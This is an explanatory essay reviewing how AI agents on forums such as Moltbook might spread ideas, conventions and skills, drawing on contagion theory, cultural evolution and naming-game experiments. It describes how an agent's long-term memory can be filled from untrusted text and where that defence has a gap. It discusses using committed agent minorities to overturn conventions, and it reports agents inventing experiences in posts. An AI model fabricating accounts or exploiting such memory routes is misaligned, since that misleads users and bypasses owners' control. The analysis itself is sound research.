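# Whether AI agents with memory form social norms, share tips and spread ideas

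## What is claimed, and how one agent can influence another

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools, so it can take many steps toward a goal with little human direction. People now leave such agents running for long periods, let them keep notes in files from one session to the next, and let them read and answer one another's messages. Some observers expect these agents to behave much as people do in groups, settling on rules, passing on useful tricks, spreading ideas and, as a network, gaining abilities that none of them had alone. Economists, linguists and computer scientists have all joined the debate, but they don't always mean the same thing by these claims.

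### What agency and memory add to a chatbot

A language model takes in text and produces a likely continuation. With a chatbot, a person types something, the model answers, and the person decides what to do next. An agent program leaves most of those decisions to the model. The model writes a command, the program carries it out and adds the result to the model's next input, and the model writes another command.

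AI Village is an experiment in which several agents share a group chat. According to Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, each session starts with a prompt that contains the agent's identity, tools, current goal, recent chat messages and memory file. The agent then takes one action at a time, such as a click or a message to the chat. After 40 actions, it has to choose what to add to the memory file. When the file gets too long, the agent summarizes it and continues with the summary.

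So one agent's message can enter another's input without a person approving it, and what happens in a session on Monday can change what an agent does on Thursday. If agents lacked either property, there would be little to debate. For example, chatbots without memory could discuss rules of conduct but wouldn't remember them in later sessions.

How much agency the members of a society need is a matter of judgement. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts agents with the trading algorithms on financial exchanges. Those algorithms interact in huge numbers under strict rules, each for its own firm's profit, but they carry out strategies that people wrote in advance, so any society there is a society of firms. On this account, an agent may take its goal from a user as long as it makes most of the decisions along the way.

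### The claim and its four parts

The best-known statements of the claim date from the first weeks of 2026, when thousands of agents joined Moltbook, a message board for AI agents. In Marginal Revolution's *The Bots are Awakening* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok described them as discussing philosophy, passing on tips and "learning new skills from one another". He also made a much stronger claim: "The emerging superintelligence isn't a machine, as widely predicted, but a network."

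He argues for that by analogy with human intelligence. He writes that it rose sharply over the last several hundred years because people got smarter as a network, though individuals did not get much smarter. He sees the same thing happening to machines, only much faster. He thinks the objection that language models merely repeat what they learned from people is obviously false. He also replies that, for many questions, it makes no difference whether AIs have real wants and goals, so long as they act as if they do.

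The second reply is good as far as it goes, but the analogy depends on agents remembering what they hear from one another, which Tabarrok doesn't argue for. People could get smarter as a network because someone who learned something from a neighbour still knew it a year later. His first example is also less clear than it looks. An agent reported that it could now operate its owner's Android phone over the internet, and it linked to a setup guide. But the owner had installed the skill that made this possible, so the agent was advertising an ability that a person had given it. It is unknown whether a second agent ever followed the guide.

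Jack Clark, who works at the AI company Anthropic, was more tentative. *Into the mist*, his essay on what he calls agent ecologies, likens Moltbook to a Wright brothers demonstration because it had tens of thousands of agents, while earlier demonstrations of agents working together had involved tens or perhaps hundreds. (Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla, also called a network on this scale unprecedented, Fortune (2026) reported.) Much of the essay consists of questions. Clark describes such sites as "a giant, shared, read/write scratchpad for an ecology of AI agents" and asks how agents might use them to influence newcomers that arrive as blank slates, and to coordinate on a large scale. He is less tentative about the pace, writing that all of it will happen "unusually quickly and at an unusual scale".

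Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) make a more scholarly version of the claim in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They argue that each earlier leap in intelligence came from a new social unit of thought, not from better individual brains. Language let knowledge build up across generations without anyone having to rebuild all of it, which the psychologist Michael Tomasello calls the cultural ratchet. They describe language models, which learn from the accumulated record of human communication, as that ratchet "made computationally active". They expect the next leap to come from mixed societies of people and agents, with people still in the loop. This prediction is different from Tabarrok's and safer, because something new done by a team of people and agents would support it without showing that agents could have done it by themselves.

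Tabarrok and Clark say little about norms. The linguist Mark Liberman had discussed them some months earlier, in the August 2025 Language Log post *Agentic culture*, where he predicted that agents would probably "form communities with practices and norms that their programmers didn't design or anticipate". His argument doesn't depend on agents having intelligence or motives. For half a century, researchers have simulated crowds of very simple programs that interact under simple rules, and the simulations produce things resembling culture and economies that nobody programmed in. Liberman expects AI agents, which also change as they interact, to do the same.

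These writers are making four claims between them:

1. Agents interact socially. They respond to one another, and what one does depends on what others have done.
2. Agents form norms, meaning shared rules about what members ought to do, which they back with approval, objection or punishment.
3. Tips and ideas pass between agents, so that one agent acts differently because of what another wrote or did.
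4. New capabilities emerge quickly as a result. The group comes to do things that its members could not have done alone, and does so soon.

Any of the first three claims can hold while the others fail. Agents may talk at length and remember none of it. A group may enforce a pointless rule and never pass on a useful trick, or it may pass on many tricks that every recipient would have worked out anyway. The claim about capabilities requires the most, because ideas have to spread, last and build on one another, and the group has to outperform a single agent with the same resources. "Quickly" also needs a benchmark, and the one Tabarrok uses, several centuries of human history, is easy to beat.

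Lee and colleagues would not yet call any of this a society. They say a society needs members with their own objectives, shared rules and governance, autonomy, and a large population with lasting interactions. They argue that no existing system has all four. A planner, a coder and a reviewer that build one program together don't qualify because all three serve a single goal. Commercial chatbots serve billions of people but don't qualify either, because they have no lasting influence on one another. This standard is a useful check on loose talk about agent civilisations, but it is stricter than most of the claim requires, since agents could trade tips or enforce a rule in a group that falls well short of a society.

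### Four routes from one agent to another

A reader objected under Liberman's post that AI systems learn from their training corpus and not from interactions. Liberman replied that this was false, because computer systems have always changed their state in response to users and databases, and used the new state later. The two were partly discussing different things. The reader was partly right, because ordinary use doesn't change a model's weights (the numbers that training sets). But an agent is a model plus the text around it, and other agents can influence that text.

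The quickest way for one agent to influence another is through the context window, the text a model can read at one moment. One agent posts a message, a second agent's program adds it to that agent's input, and the second agent's next output may change. The effect begins at once and ends when the text leaves the window. Another of Liberman's readers pointed out that a chatbot will correct itself when told it has something wrong, which is learning of a sort, but the learning disappears when the window does. The effect can last longer on long tasks, because many agents rely on what Anthropic calls compaction, in which the model condenses a long conversation into a summary and continues from there. Another agent's remark outlasts the original text if the summary includes it.

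Long-term memory carries ideas from one session to the next. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) wiped their agents' context between sessions, so an idea lasted only if an agent wrote it to its files. How long it then lasts depends on the file. According to its *Memory overview*, OpenClaw, the open-source agent program that many Moltbook users ran, loads a long-term memory file at the start of a session, along with the daily notes for today and yesterday. Older notes stay on disk, and the agent sees them only if a search finds them. A remark in the daily notes can therefore influence the agent automatically for about two days, while one in the long-term file can keep doing so until someone deletes it or a newer entry replaces it.

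By the second half of 2026, OpenClaw's developers had made that last step hard for outsiders. A scheduled background process, which they call dreaming, decides which notes to promote to the long-term file. OpenClaw labels notes by origin and treats anything from web pages, tool output or strangers in a group chat as untrusted. The agent can store and search such text, but the process won't promote it, however often the agent looks it up. Sessions that start on a timer can't supply notes for promotion either, so an agent's scheduled visits to a forum would not add to its long-term file by this path.

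The developers acknowledge a gap in the rule. The label depends on who sent the message that started the turn, so if an owner asks an agent to read something and the agent restates it, the restatement is treated as if it came from the owner. Deletion is also incomplete. The command described in OpenClaw's *Memory provenance and deletion* removes only the notes that the program can trace to a chosen session.

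Skill files are better for passing on know-how. In the Agent Skills format, a skill is a folder with a file of written instructions and, optionally, scripts and reference material. At startup the agent sees only each skill's name and description. When a task matches a description, the agent reads the full instructions and follows them, running the bundled scripts if needed. Anthropic developed the format and, according to its *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*, published it as an open standard in December 2025, so a skill from one company's agent can work in another's. A skill affects the agent for as long as the folder stays installed, but only on tasks that call for it. Copying the folder also reproduces the skill exactly, which matters for tips because a procedure retold with one step wrong may be useless.

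Training is the slowest and most durable route. Agents' posts are on the public internet, and a developer who uses them as training data builds them into the next model's weights. Clark imagines someone doing this deliberately, by filtering Moltbook for rich discussions and solved problems and turning the site into a training environment for future systems, which then join the site themselves. Training a model on statements about an AI can be enough to change how it behaves as that AI. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When asked to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training had included no demonstrations of this.

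Material that enters a new model through training reaches every copy of it, including agents that never used the forum, and stays until further training overwrites it or the model is retired. But this route has no effect until the next training run, and developers can keep the material out. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*, expected AI companies to "think hard before including any of this".

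### Why agents sound social, and why that proves little

Models learn to predict text that people wrote, much of it conversation. Marks and colleagues point out that to predict how a web forum discussion continues, a model has to simulate the participants, including their goals, personalities and writing styles. Later training refines one of these simulated characters, the helpful assistant. Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely this account explains AI behaviour. If it is even roughly right, a model will thank, tease, quarrel and start clubs whenever its input looks like a place where people do those things, even if it has learned nothing from another agent.

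Moltbook's layout follows Reddit's, and Alexander noted that Reddit is one of the prime sources of training data, so AIs ought to be unusually good at simulating Redditors. He added that a forum of bots on Reddit itself had shown this long before. The one advance he saw was that agents on Moltbook in some sense play themselves, since each simulates an AI agent with the tasks and owner it actually has. The sceptics behind the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 draw a harsher conclusion. They say chatbots trained on Reddit produce Reddit-like replies when their input looks like Reddit, and they call the result "at best interactive fiction".

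Both the enthusiast and the sceptic should therefore expect lively, sociable threads, so the threads are poor evidence for either view. In Bayesian terms, a thread's value as evidence depends on how much more likely it is to appear if a tip really changed an agent's work than if the agents were only continuing a familiar kind of text. For most threads that ratio is probably close to one. Alexander was nearly fooled by a thread in which an agent thanked another for a workflow and said that it used to spend weeks debating the right software architecture. Agents of its kind had existed for only a few weeks, and none could think about architecture for that long, so the story was made up.

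### Conventions and norms, transmission and convergence

A convention is an arbitrary choice that each member of a group follows because the others do. A norm also carries a sense that members ought to follow it. In one experiment, researchers repeatedly paired agents at random and had each pick a name from a shared pool, rewarding both if the names matched and penalizing both if they didn't. Over many rounds, a whole population could settle on one name. City St George's, University of London, announced the experiment as one about social norms, but the shared name is a convention by these definitions. The penalty came from the researchers' rules and fell on both partners alike, and neither agent had to think the other had done wrong. A rule against spam would be a norm if other agents rebuked spammers or stopped paying attention to them for spamming.

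The other distinction is between transmission, in which one agent changes because of another, and convergence, in which agents become alike for whatever reason. Agents can converge without influencing one another if they run on the same model or face the same situation.

Alexander's two essays have an example of each. An agent called Eudaemon_0 took up *ikhlas*, an Islamic idea of sincerity, and then mentioned it everywhere. It had apparently picked up the idea from an agent whose owner used that agent for reminders of prayer times. Transmission is plausible here because, as far as Alexander could tell, no other agent had done anything like it. He guessed that a messaging app was keeping the idea permanently in Eudaemon_0's prompt. When he sent his own copy of Claude to the site, its comments were much like the other agents'. Convergence is the obvious explanation, since most of the agents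 there ran on the same model, but his agent could also have picked up the tone from posts it read. Settling the question would require comparing two identical agents, only one of which had seen the posts.

Since the agents are so alike, Alexander also asks why one copy would know a trick that another doesn't. He answers that copies may discover different things while working on their own projects, but he leaves open whether that happens often enough to make swapping tips worthwhile.

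### Real causes and real effects

In Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, written after Moltbook's first weekend, Alexander asks whether the agents' talk has real causes and real effects. He sets aside whether they are conscious or mean what they say.

Suppose an agent posts that it hates its life because its owner has it working on a cryptocurrency site. The post has a real cause if the site exists and the agent is more likely to complain when the project is full of bugs or the owner keeps changing the requirements. Even the "hating" can be partly tested by telling the agent the next day to make money, offering it a choice between another crypto site and a drop-shipping business, and seeing whether it now leans away from crypto.

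A religion that agents founded on the site would have an effect if it forbade tool calls on the Sabbath and its members then stopped calling tools that day in their ordinary work, delaying a programmer's project. Agents' complaints about their poor memories would have an effect if the agents then built software that changed how their memory works. Alexander also counts effects on the site itself, such as a moderation policy that agents devise and maintain against spammers. He compares such cases to a man who plays a barbarian warlord at a Renaissance fair so faithfully that he raises a horde, pillages the bank and overthrows the mayor, at which point there is little to gain from insisting that he is only playing.

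The test extends Tabarrok's "as if" by requiring an agent that acts as if it held a belief to do so away from the forum too. By this standard Alexander judged Moltbook "not too real yet". Agents founded things and then abandoned them, which he attributed to the limited length of the tasks they could manage alone, then about four hours of human work. He added that this length was doubling every five months, that whatever became possible would happen fast, and that he could not say whether pretended plotting would become real once agents were competent enough. His verdict would therefore soon be out of date, since at that rate four hours in February 2026 would become sixteen by December.

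The test cannot show that one agent influenced another, because an effect can be real without another agent having caused it. If tool calls did stop on the Sabbath, the owner might have written the rule into the prompt. Fortune noted that people may have written or prompted some of the most sensational posts on the site. Copies of one model might also arrive at the same rule separately. Attributing the change to another agent requires ruling out both human instructions and this separate arrival at the same rule.

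## What theories of contagion and cultural evolution predict

Researchers modeled how things spread and improve in human groups long before AI agents existed. Epidemiologists have a model for infections, which other researchers have applied to ideas. Sociologists have one for conventions, and anthropologists have one for skills. Some of these models' assumptions fail for agents in important ways, but the models still describe the spread of ideas in measurable quantities and make definite predictions about memory.

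### When an idea spreads

The epidemiologists' quantity is the basic reproduction number, usually written R0 and here simply R. Jones (2019), in *Notes On R0*, defines it as the expected number of new cases that a single typical infection produces when everyone else is still susceptible. Applied to an idea, it is a product of three things:

R = c × p × d

Here c is the number of other agents that a holder of the idea reaches per day, p is the chance that one such contact leads to adoption, and d is the number of days the holder keeps the idea. If R is above 1, each holder passes the idea to more than one other agent, on average, before losing it, and the number of holders grows. If R is below 1, the idea dies out, though it may spread by chance for a short time first.

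In an invented example, an agent mentions an idea to ten others a day, and 2% of them take it up. If the idea lasts half a day, until the agent's context window empties, R is 10 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.1, and the idea dies out. If a memory file keeps it for 30 days, R is 10 × 0.02 × 30 = 6, and the idea spreads even though it is no more persuasive. R reaches 1 when the idea lasts five days. A remark that lasts two days in OpenClaw's daily notes would have an R of only 0.4, while an entry in the long-term file could last long enough to spread. This assumes that the agent keeps mentioning the idea for as long as the file contains it. If the agent never mentions it, c is zero and the file makes no difference.

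R has no unit of time, so a high value doesn't mean fast growth. In the model Jones uses, the number of holders at first grows by a fraction cp − 1/d each day. In the 30-day example that is about 0.17, so the number doubles roughly every four days. With a hundred contacts a day instead of ten, it would double in eight or nine hours. This is the best theoretical reason to expect ideas to spread quickly among agents, since an agent can read a hundred posts far more easily than a person can have a hundred conversations.

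The share of agents holding an idea also stops growing before it reaches 100%. The standard model treats recovered patients as immune, but an agent that has lost an idea can pick it up again. When the model allows for this, the share settles at 1 − 1/R, or five in six when R is 6.

The weakest assumption is probably that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, which Jones calls "often the most problematic". If some have more contacts than others, the R calculated from the average number of contacts must be multiplied by 1 + v², where v is the standard deviation of the number of contacts divided by its mean. A v of 3 would raise the earlier R of 0.1 to 1. But this correction comes from work on sexually transmitted disease, where people with many partners both catch more infections and pass more on. An agent whose posts are read by thousands of others may read little itself, in which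 case the correction is too large.

Ideas may not spread the way diseases do. *The power of a good idea* applied several epidemic models to the spread of Feynman diagrams, a method of calculation in physics, through the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union from the late 1940s. It found the models useful but in need of modification, and cautioned that a calculating tool may not represent ideas in general. That caution matters less for agents' tips, many of which are tools of this kind.

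### When one exposure is not enough

The formula above describes what sociologists call a simple contagion, in which each contact has its own chance of success and a single contact can be enough. For example, people will repeat news after hearing it once. In a complex contagion, adoption needs affirmation from several sources. Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, give high-risk social movements as an example. Few people will join a dangerous protest because one acquaintance did.

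The difference affects which networks spread things well. A long tie connects two people whose friends don't otherwise know one another. Long ties carry news quickly into new parts of a network, but the person at the other end hears it from only one contact. *The Theory of Complex Contagions* describes a simulation in which adding long ties stopped a complex contagion. Centola later tested this on people, and MIT News reported that they were more likely to take up new health practices in networks with dense clusters of connections.

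Later modelling has weakened the conclusion. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) finds that long ties help when adoption is somewhat random, so that a few people adopt before they have had the usual number of exposures. Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2025), in *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off between reach and reinforcement*, varied both the chance of adoption and the strength of reinforcement to find out when clustering helps. Random adoption probably describes agents better, because language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so two copies given the same post may respond differently.

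In a complex contagion, where adoption takes repeated exposure, the agent that holds an idea has to keep it, and the agent that hasn't yet adopted it has to remember having come across it. If an agent reads one recommendation on Monday and another on Thursday, but saved no record of the first, it will treat the second as its first exposure. A forum can get around this because a thread with ten approving replies puts all ten into one context window. Those replies may come from copies of one model, in which case they are hardly independent opinions. A careful person would discount them, but it is an open question whether an agent would.

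### How a minority overturns a convention

A new convention has to displace one that already works, and whoever switches first is worse off. According to critical mass theory, a minority that never wavers can still bring the rest over if it makes up a large enough share of the group. Estimates of that share range from about 10% in simulations of language conventions to 30% or even close to 40% in studies of gender conventions in corporate leadership. Observational studies couldn't settle the question because researchers can't vary the size of a minority in a real company.

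In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. Each group played a name-matching game for real money, in which players named a pictured face. A team at City St George's later gave a version of this game to language models. Each group soon settled on one name, and the researchers then brought in confederates who always used a different one.

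In the five groups where confederates made up at most 21% of members, the old name survived, and on average only 6% of the ordinary members were using the new name at the end. In the other five groups, where confederates made up 25% to 31%, between 72% and 100% of the ordinary members adopted the new name. In one matched pair of groups, the new name failed in one and took hold in the other, which had just one more confederate.

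Centola and colleagues' explanation is based on memory. In their model, each person chooses whichever name would have earned the most over a fixed number of recent meetings. Suppose a quarter of the group are confederates who always use the new name, and everyone else uses the old one. Someone who remembers five meetings has about a 10% chance of having met the new name in most of them by luck. With 13 meetings, the chance is about 2%. Each person who switches makes the new name more common, so others become likelier to switch. Above some share of confederates, the critical mass, switching sustains itself. Longer memories make lucky runs rarer and so raise the critical mass, although in the model it stays well below 50% even when people remember more than 100 meetings. The participants behaved as if they remembered about 12 meetings, for which the model predicts a critical mass of 24.3% in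 large groups.

Memory therefore gives a new idea more time to spread in one theory, but makes an established convention harder to change in the other.

Ten groups is a small sample, and Centola and colleagues say that 25% isn't a universal value. Nobody in the experiment was attached to a name for its own sake, but when the researchers gave simulated members a bias toward the old convention, the threshold rose only slightly. The threshold may also be far lower in real cases. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), which describes the later experiment with language models, cites reports of minorities as small as 0.3% setting off substantial linguistic and social change.

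The larger difference may be that it is easier to make agents stick to a convention. Few people will lose money round after round to stick with a name, but an agent's owner can make it do so with one line in a prompt and run as many copies as the budget allows. Centola and colleagues already worried about governments and organizations placing confederates in online communities, and agents make such confederates much cheaper.

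### When a group gets better at something

For the claim about new capabilities to hold, ideas must build on one another as well as spread. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) presents one of the most influential and most disputed models of this process. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich wanted to explain why the people of Tasmania seemed to have lost technology. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items, while people across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more. Bone tools had disappeared from the Tasmanian archaeological record thousands of years earlier.

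In the model, N learners all try to copy the most skilled person among them. Copying is difficult, so most of them end up worse than the person they copied. A few do better, through luck or experiment, and everyone then copies the best of those. The average skill of the group, z, changes in each round by

Δz = −α + β(ε + ln N)

Here α is the copying loss, or how far the most common result falls short of the original. β measures how widely learners' results spread around that point, N is the number of people who learn from one another, and ln N is its natural logarithm. Henrich assumes that results follow a bell-like curve with a long upper tail. On that curve, the best of N results lies on average β(ε + ln N) above the most common one, where ε is a constant of about 0.577. The second term is therefore what the group gains by having many attempts to choose from.

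Skill holds steady when the two balance, which gives a smallest workable population of

N* = e^(α/β − ε)

A skill with α/β = 5 needs e^4.423, or about 83, learners. A smaller group gradually loses the skill, and a larger one improves it. Adding 1 to α/β multiplies the required number by about 2.7. A skill with α/β = 8 needs about 1,670 learners, so a population that fell from 4,000 to 1,000 would go from improving that skill to losing it, but would keep improving the easier one. Henrich argues that something like this happened in Tasmania, where stone tools became somewhat finer as bone tools vanished.

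Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both the model and the historical evidence for it. Their main theoretical objection is to the assumption that everyone copies the best. Field studies suggest that children in small societies learn mostly from their parents, and simulations in which people copy only their parents, or copy whatever is most common, show no link between population size and skill. They also object to equating "complex" with "hard to copy". They point out that bone points are the only artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. A bone point is easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough, and Tasmanians kept making baskets and bark canoes, which were harder. Of eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation, only two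 found that it mattered.

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, reply that the model never needed everyone to copy the best. If people do so only a fraction p of the time and otherwise copy their parents, the equation becomes

Δz = p[−α + β(ε + ln N)]

Change is slower, but the threshold stays the same unless p is exactly zero. Defenders of the theory say the negative studies counted only the people in each society, whereas the theory concerns everyone who shares information, including neighbouring groups. They also cite laboratory experiments in which larger and better-connected groups built up more skill.

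The first reply is only partly convincing. The factor p shrinks the copying loss as well as the other terms, so in the equation, learning from parents involves no loss on average. If children do lose something when they copy their parents, the threshold rises. The point about headcounts is stronger, but it makes the theory harder to test on ancient societies, where nobody recorded who talked to whom. This is less of a problem for agents, because researchers can log every exchange. Both sides accept that a larger population doesn't help if people copy only their parents. So whether a network of agents improves should depend heavily on whether its members can recognize better work and choose to copy it.

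### Where agents break the assumptions

In *Machine culture* (2023), Brinkmann, Baumann, Henrich and colleagues argue that intelligent machines change all three basic processes of cultural evolution: variation (how different traits arise), transmission (how they are passed on) and selection (which of them people or machines keep). Most of their cases involve people as well as machines, such as the Go players whose decisions improved suddenly after the program AlphaGo appeared in 2016, partly through new moves that the program had not played. Applying the framework to agents that learn from one another goes beyond most of these cases, but each process has a counterpart in Henrich's model.

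Variation corresponds to β, and copies of one model are likely to have too little of it, because a thousand copies given one problem may make much the same attempts. In the example with α/β = 5, halving β raises the smallest workable population from 83 to about 12,400. A head count can also mislead, because a thousand agents that think alike may amount to only a few independent learners. Different tasks, owners and notes would restore some of the variety. Machines can still find new strategies, as AlphaGo Zero did. This successor to AlphaGo trained without human games, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days and found strategies beyond those of human players.

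Transmission corresponds to α, and agents can copy skill files exactly, an advantage no human group has had. Henrich notes that with perfect replication α and β are both zero, so skill neither decays nor improves. But an agent can copy a file exactly and then experiment with it, which keeps α at zero and β above zero. Under the equation, skill then improves in a group of any size, even a single agent, so there is no minimum population. Each additional agent still helps, but less than the one before. Going from 100 agents to 10,000 raises the rate of improvement from about 5.2β to 9.8β, which is less than double.

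This advantage doesn't extend to tips that agents retell in their own words. Brinkmann and colleagues expect machines to preserve knowledge more faithfully, but warn that repeated transmission tends to strengthen whatever biases the transmitters have. They describe a similar danger in training, called "model collapse", in which the output of models trained repeatedly on machine-made text can narrow to very few traits. A forum whose posts were used to train each new generation of agents could lose the variety it depended on this way.

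Selection corresponds to copying the best, and how well agents do it probably varies by task. An agent can test a tip for making a program run faster by timing the program. For a tip about how to organize notes, it may have only other agents' enthusiasm as evidence, and some of those agents will be making up their experiences.

Easy contact between agents raises c in the contagion formula and lets N come closer to the size of the whole network. But an agent still can't use everything it encounters, because its context window is finite. Fogarty and colleagues (2017) found a comparable limit in a model of human culture, where populations whose members had low cognitive capacity relative to population size accumulated fewer traits than earlier theory predicted.

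*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) compared 15 all-human populations with 15 that included three machines in the first generation. Each population had five generations of eight members. The machines had a lasting effect on how people solved problems when the machines found strategies that people usually miss but can easily learn. By analogy, a tip between copies of one model is valuable if most copies would not find it alone but any copy can follow it. Tips about a particular owner's software or an undocumented fault could qualify, but general advice probably wouldn't.

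Some scholars would not treat models as members of a culture at all. In *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026), Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans argue that large models are more like markets, bureaucracies or the printing press, technologies that reorganize what people have already made. On that view, two copies of a model can teach each other little beyond what each has learned while working, so memory is again the thing to test.

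### Predictions to test

1. Giving agents long-term memory should make little difference to an idea's spread until R passes 1, and a large difference after that.
2. If adoption is a complex contagion, the chance of adopting should jump once an agent has met several separate sources. Agents without memory should adopt only when those sources appear together in one context window.
3. A committed minority should fail to overturn a convention at one size and succeed at a slightly larger one, probably between 10% and 40% of the group. Agents that remember more interactions should need a larger minority.
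4. Groups that mix different models or different kinds of work should accumulate more improvements than equally large groups of copies doing the same work.
5. Groups that retell procedures in prose should lose the difficult ones first, while groups that copy skill files should keep both the difficult and the easy ones.
6. Each tenfold increase in the number of agents should add about the same amount to the rate of improvement, and should add little where agents can't tell a better method from a worse one.

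## Experiments on shared conventions

Conventions are easier to study in a laboratory than norms or useful tips, because researchers can make the choice arbitrary. If every agent in a group ends up using the letter M when Q would have worked just as well, either the agents influenced one another or they all favored M from the start. An experiment can distinguish between these explanations.

### The naming game

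The standard experiment is the naming game, which began as a mathematical model of how a population comes to share a vocabulary. Each player keeps a list of possible names for an object. The list is empty at first, and the game repeats these steps:

1. Two players meet at random, one as speaker and one as hearer.
2. The speaker says a name from its list, or invents one if the list is empty.
3. If the name is new to the hearer, the hearer adds it to its own list.
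4. If the hearer already has the name, both players delete all their other names.

The lists grow at first as names spread. Once matches become common, players delete names faster than they add them, and one name becomes dominant. No player sees the whole group, and the rules don't reward the group for agreeing.

Ashery and colleagues at City St George's adapted the game for language models. Their program picks two agents at random and sends each a prompt containing the rules, a shuffled list of allowed letters and a record of that agent's last five rounds. Each agent picks a letter without seeing the other's pick. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. The program then adds the round to both records and drops the oldest entry from each.

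The prompt describes a 100-round game between Player 1 and Player 2, without mentioning a group, and the agent has to pick for Player 1. The agent therefore has good reason to think it played its last five rounds against one partner, when it usually played them against several.

### Agreement among 24 agents

The main experiment tested four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama (2, 3 and 3.1). Each group had 24 agents, all running on the same model and choosing from ten letters. Two agents choosing at random would match one time in ten, but groups on all four models came to agree on a single letter. All but those on Llama 2, the oldest model, did so by population round 15. In its later work, the team defines a population round as a number of pairings equal to the number of agents, which would mean each agent had played about 30 times by then. In a typical run, several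 letters were about equally popular at first, then one pulled ahead and the rest quickly disappeared.

Groups of 200 agents needed a similar number of population rounds. The large group size makes this result stronger, because agents seldom meet the same partner twice and so pairs have little chance to form a private habit.

Agents also reached agreement when they could choose from all 26 letters, but that run is weak evidence that they influenced each other. Ashery and colleagues found that Llama 3 agents with no record of past interactions overwhelmingly picked A, and that their groups then settled on A. The agents would mostly have agreed without interacting. The ten-letter list left out A, and Claude and Llama 2 agents showed no clear preference in their first choices from it, so the agreement in those two models' groups must have come from interaction.

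### How even-handed agents make a lopsided group

Some of the ten letters became the convention more often than would be expected if all ten were equally good. To find out why, Ashery and colleagues cut the list to two letters, Q and M.

On its first turn, a Llama 3.1 agent picked M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with a fair coin. But all 40 groups of these agents settled on M, because of how each agent responds to its record of past rounds. After one round, an agent that matched its partner keeps its letter over 99% of the time, and an agent that didn't match nearly always switches to its partner's letter. Averaged over the four possible records at that point, the chance of picking M is 48.7%, still close to even.

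The bias toward M appears after two rounds. An agent that played M against Q, then Q against M, next picks M 84.8% of the time. When the two letters are swapped throughout this history, the agent picks Q only 45.1% of the time, whereas an unbiased agent would pick it the same 84.8% of the time. Over the eight most likely two-round histories, the average chance of picking M is 56.3%. The bias then reinforces itself, because each agent that picks M makes the next agent to pick M more likely to find a match.

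Llama 3 groups chose M in all 40 runs, Llama 2 groups in 36 and Claude groups in 26. Fair coins would produce a split at least as uneven as Claude's about 8% of the time, so the evidence for a group preference in Claude is weak. The results also depended on which letters were offered. Llama 3 groups always chose X over Y, but chose F over J in only 24 of 40 runs. The training that turns a model into an assistant doesn't seem to cause these preferences. A version of Llama 3.1 without that training was given two random strings that it was equally likely to choose at first, and after one round it favored one of them 63% to 37%.

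The same team extended this work in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), which used four models and eleven pairs of socially loaded words, such as "her" and "his". An agent that remembers up to five rounds of a two-word game can have only 1,365 different records. The researchers measured how likely each model was to pick each word given each record, then simulated groups from those probabilities without calling the model again.

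Interaction sometimes strengthened agents' first-turn preference, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes created a new one. For instance, a single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more settled on "gay". Single agents running on Qwen, Phi, GPT-4o and Llama had nearly identical preferences between "her" and "his", but the Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her" and the GPT-4o and Llama groups on "his". Flint and colleagues call this mismatch between a group's choice and its members' first choices "collective misalignment", whether or not it conflicts with human values.

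Their method also shows that "individually unbiased" is slightly misleading. The table of responses describes one agent, and the group's preference follows from that table. The bias is therefore in the individual model, but a test of first choices can't detect it because it appears only when the agent has a mixed record.

Group size strongly affected which word the group settled on. With GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", the group settled on "African" in 59.9% of runs with three agents, 72.0% with ten, 98.1% with 100 and practically all with 1,000. A few chance matches early on can decide the result in a small group, but chance averages out in a large one, so the model's bias toward one word decides it. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. There were exceptions, such as large Llama groups, which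 never settled on either "old" or "young".

This makes it harder to distinguish transmission from convergence. The agents within each group did influence one another, but two large groups of copies that never exchanged a message would still end up with the same word. An observer who found both groups using it might wrongly conclude that one had copied the other.

### Overturning a settled name

Ashery and colleagues also tested whether a committed minority could overturn a convention, as critical mass theory predicts. They filled every agent's record with successful rounds on one letter and then brought in agents that always played the other. These are the smallest numbers of committed agents that brought the whole group over:

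| Model | Agents in group | To overturn M | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

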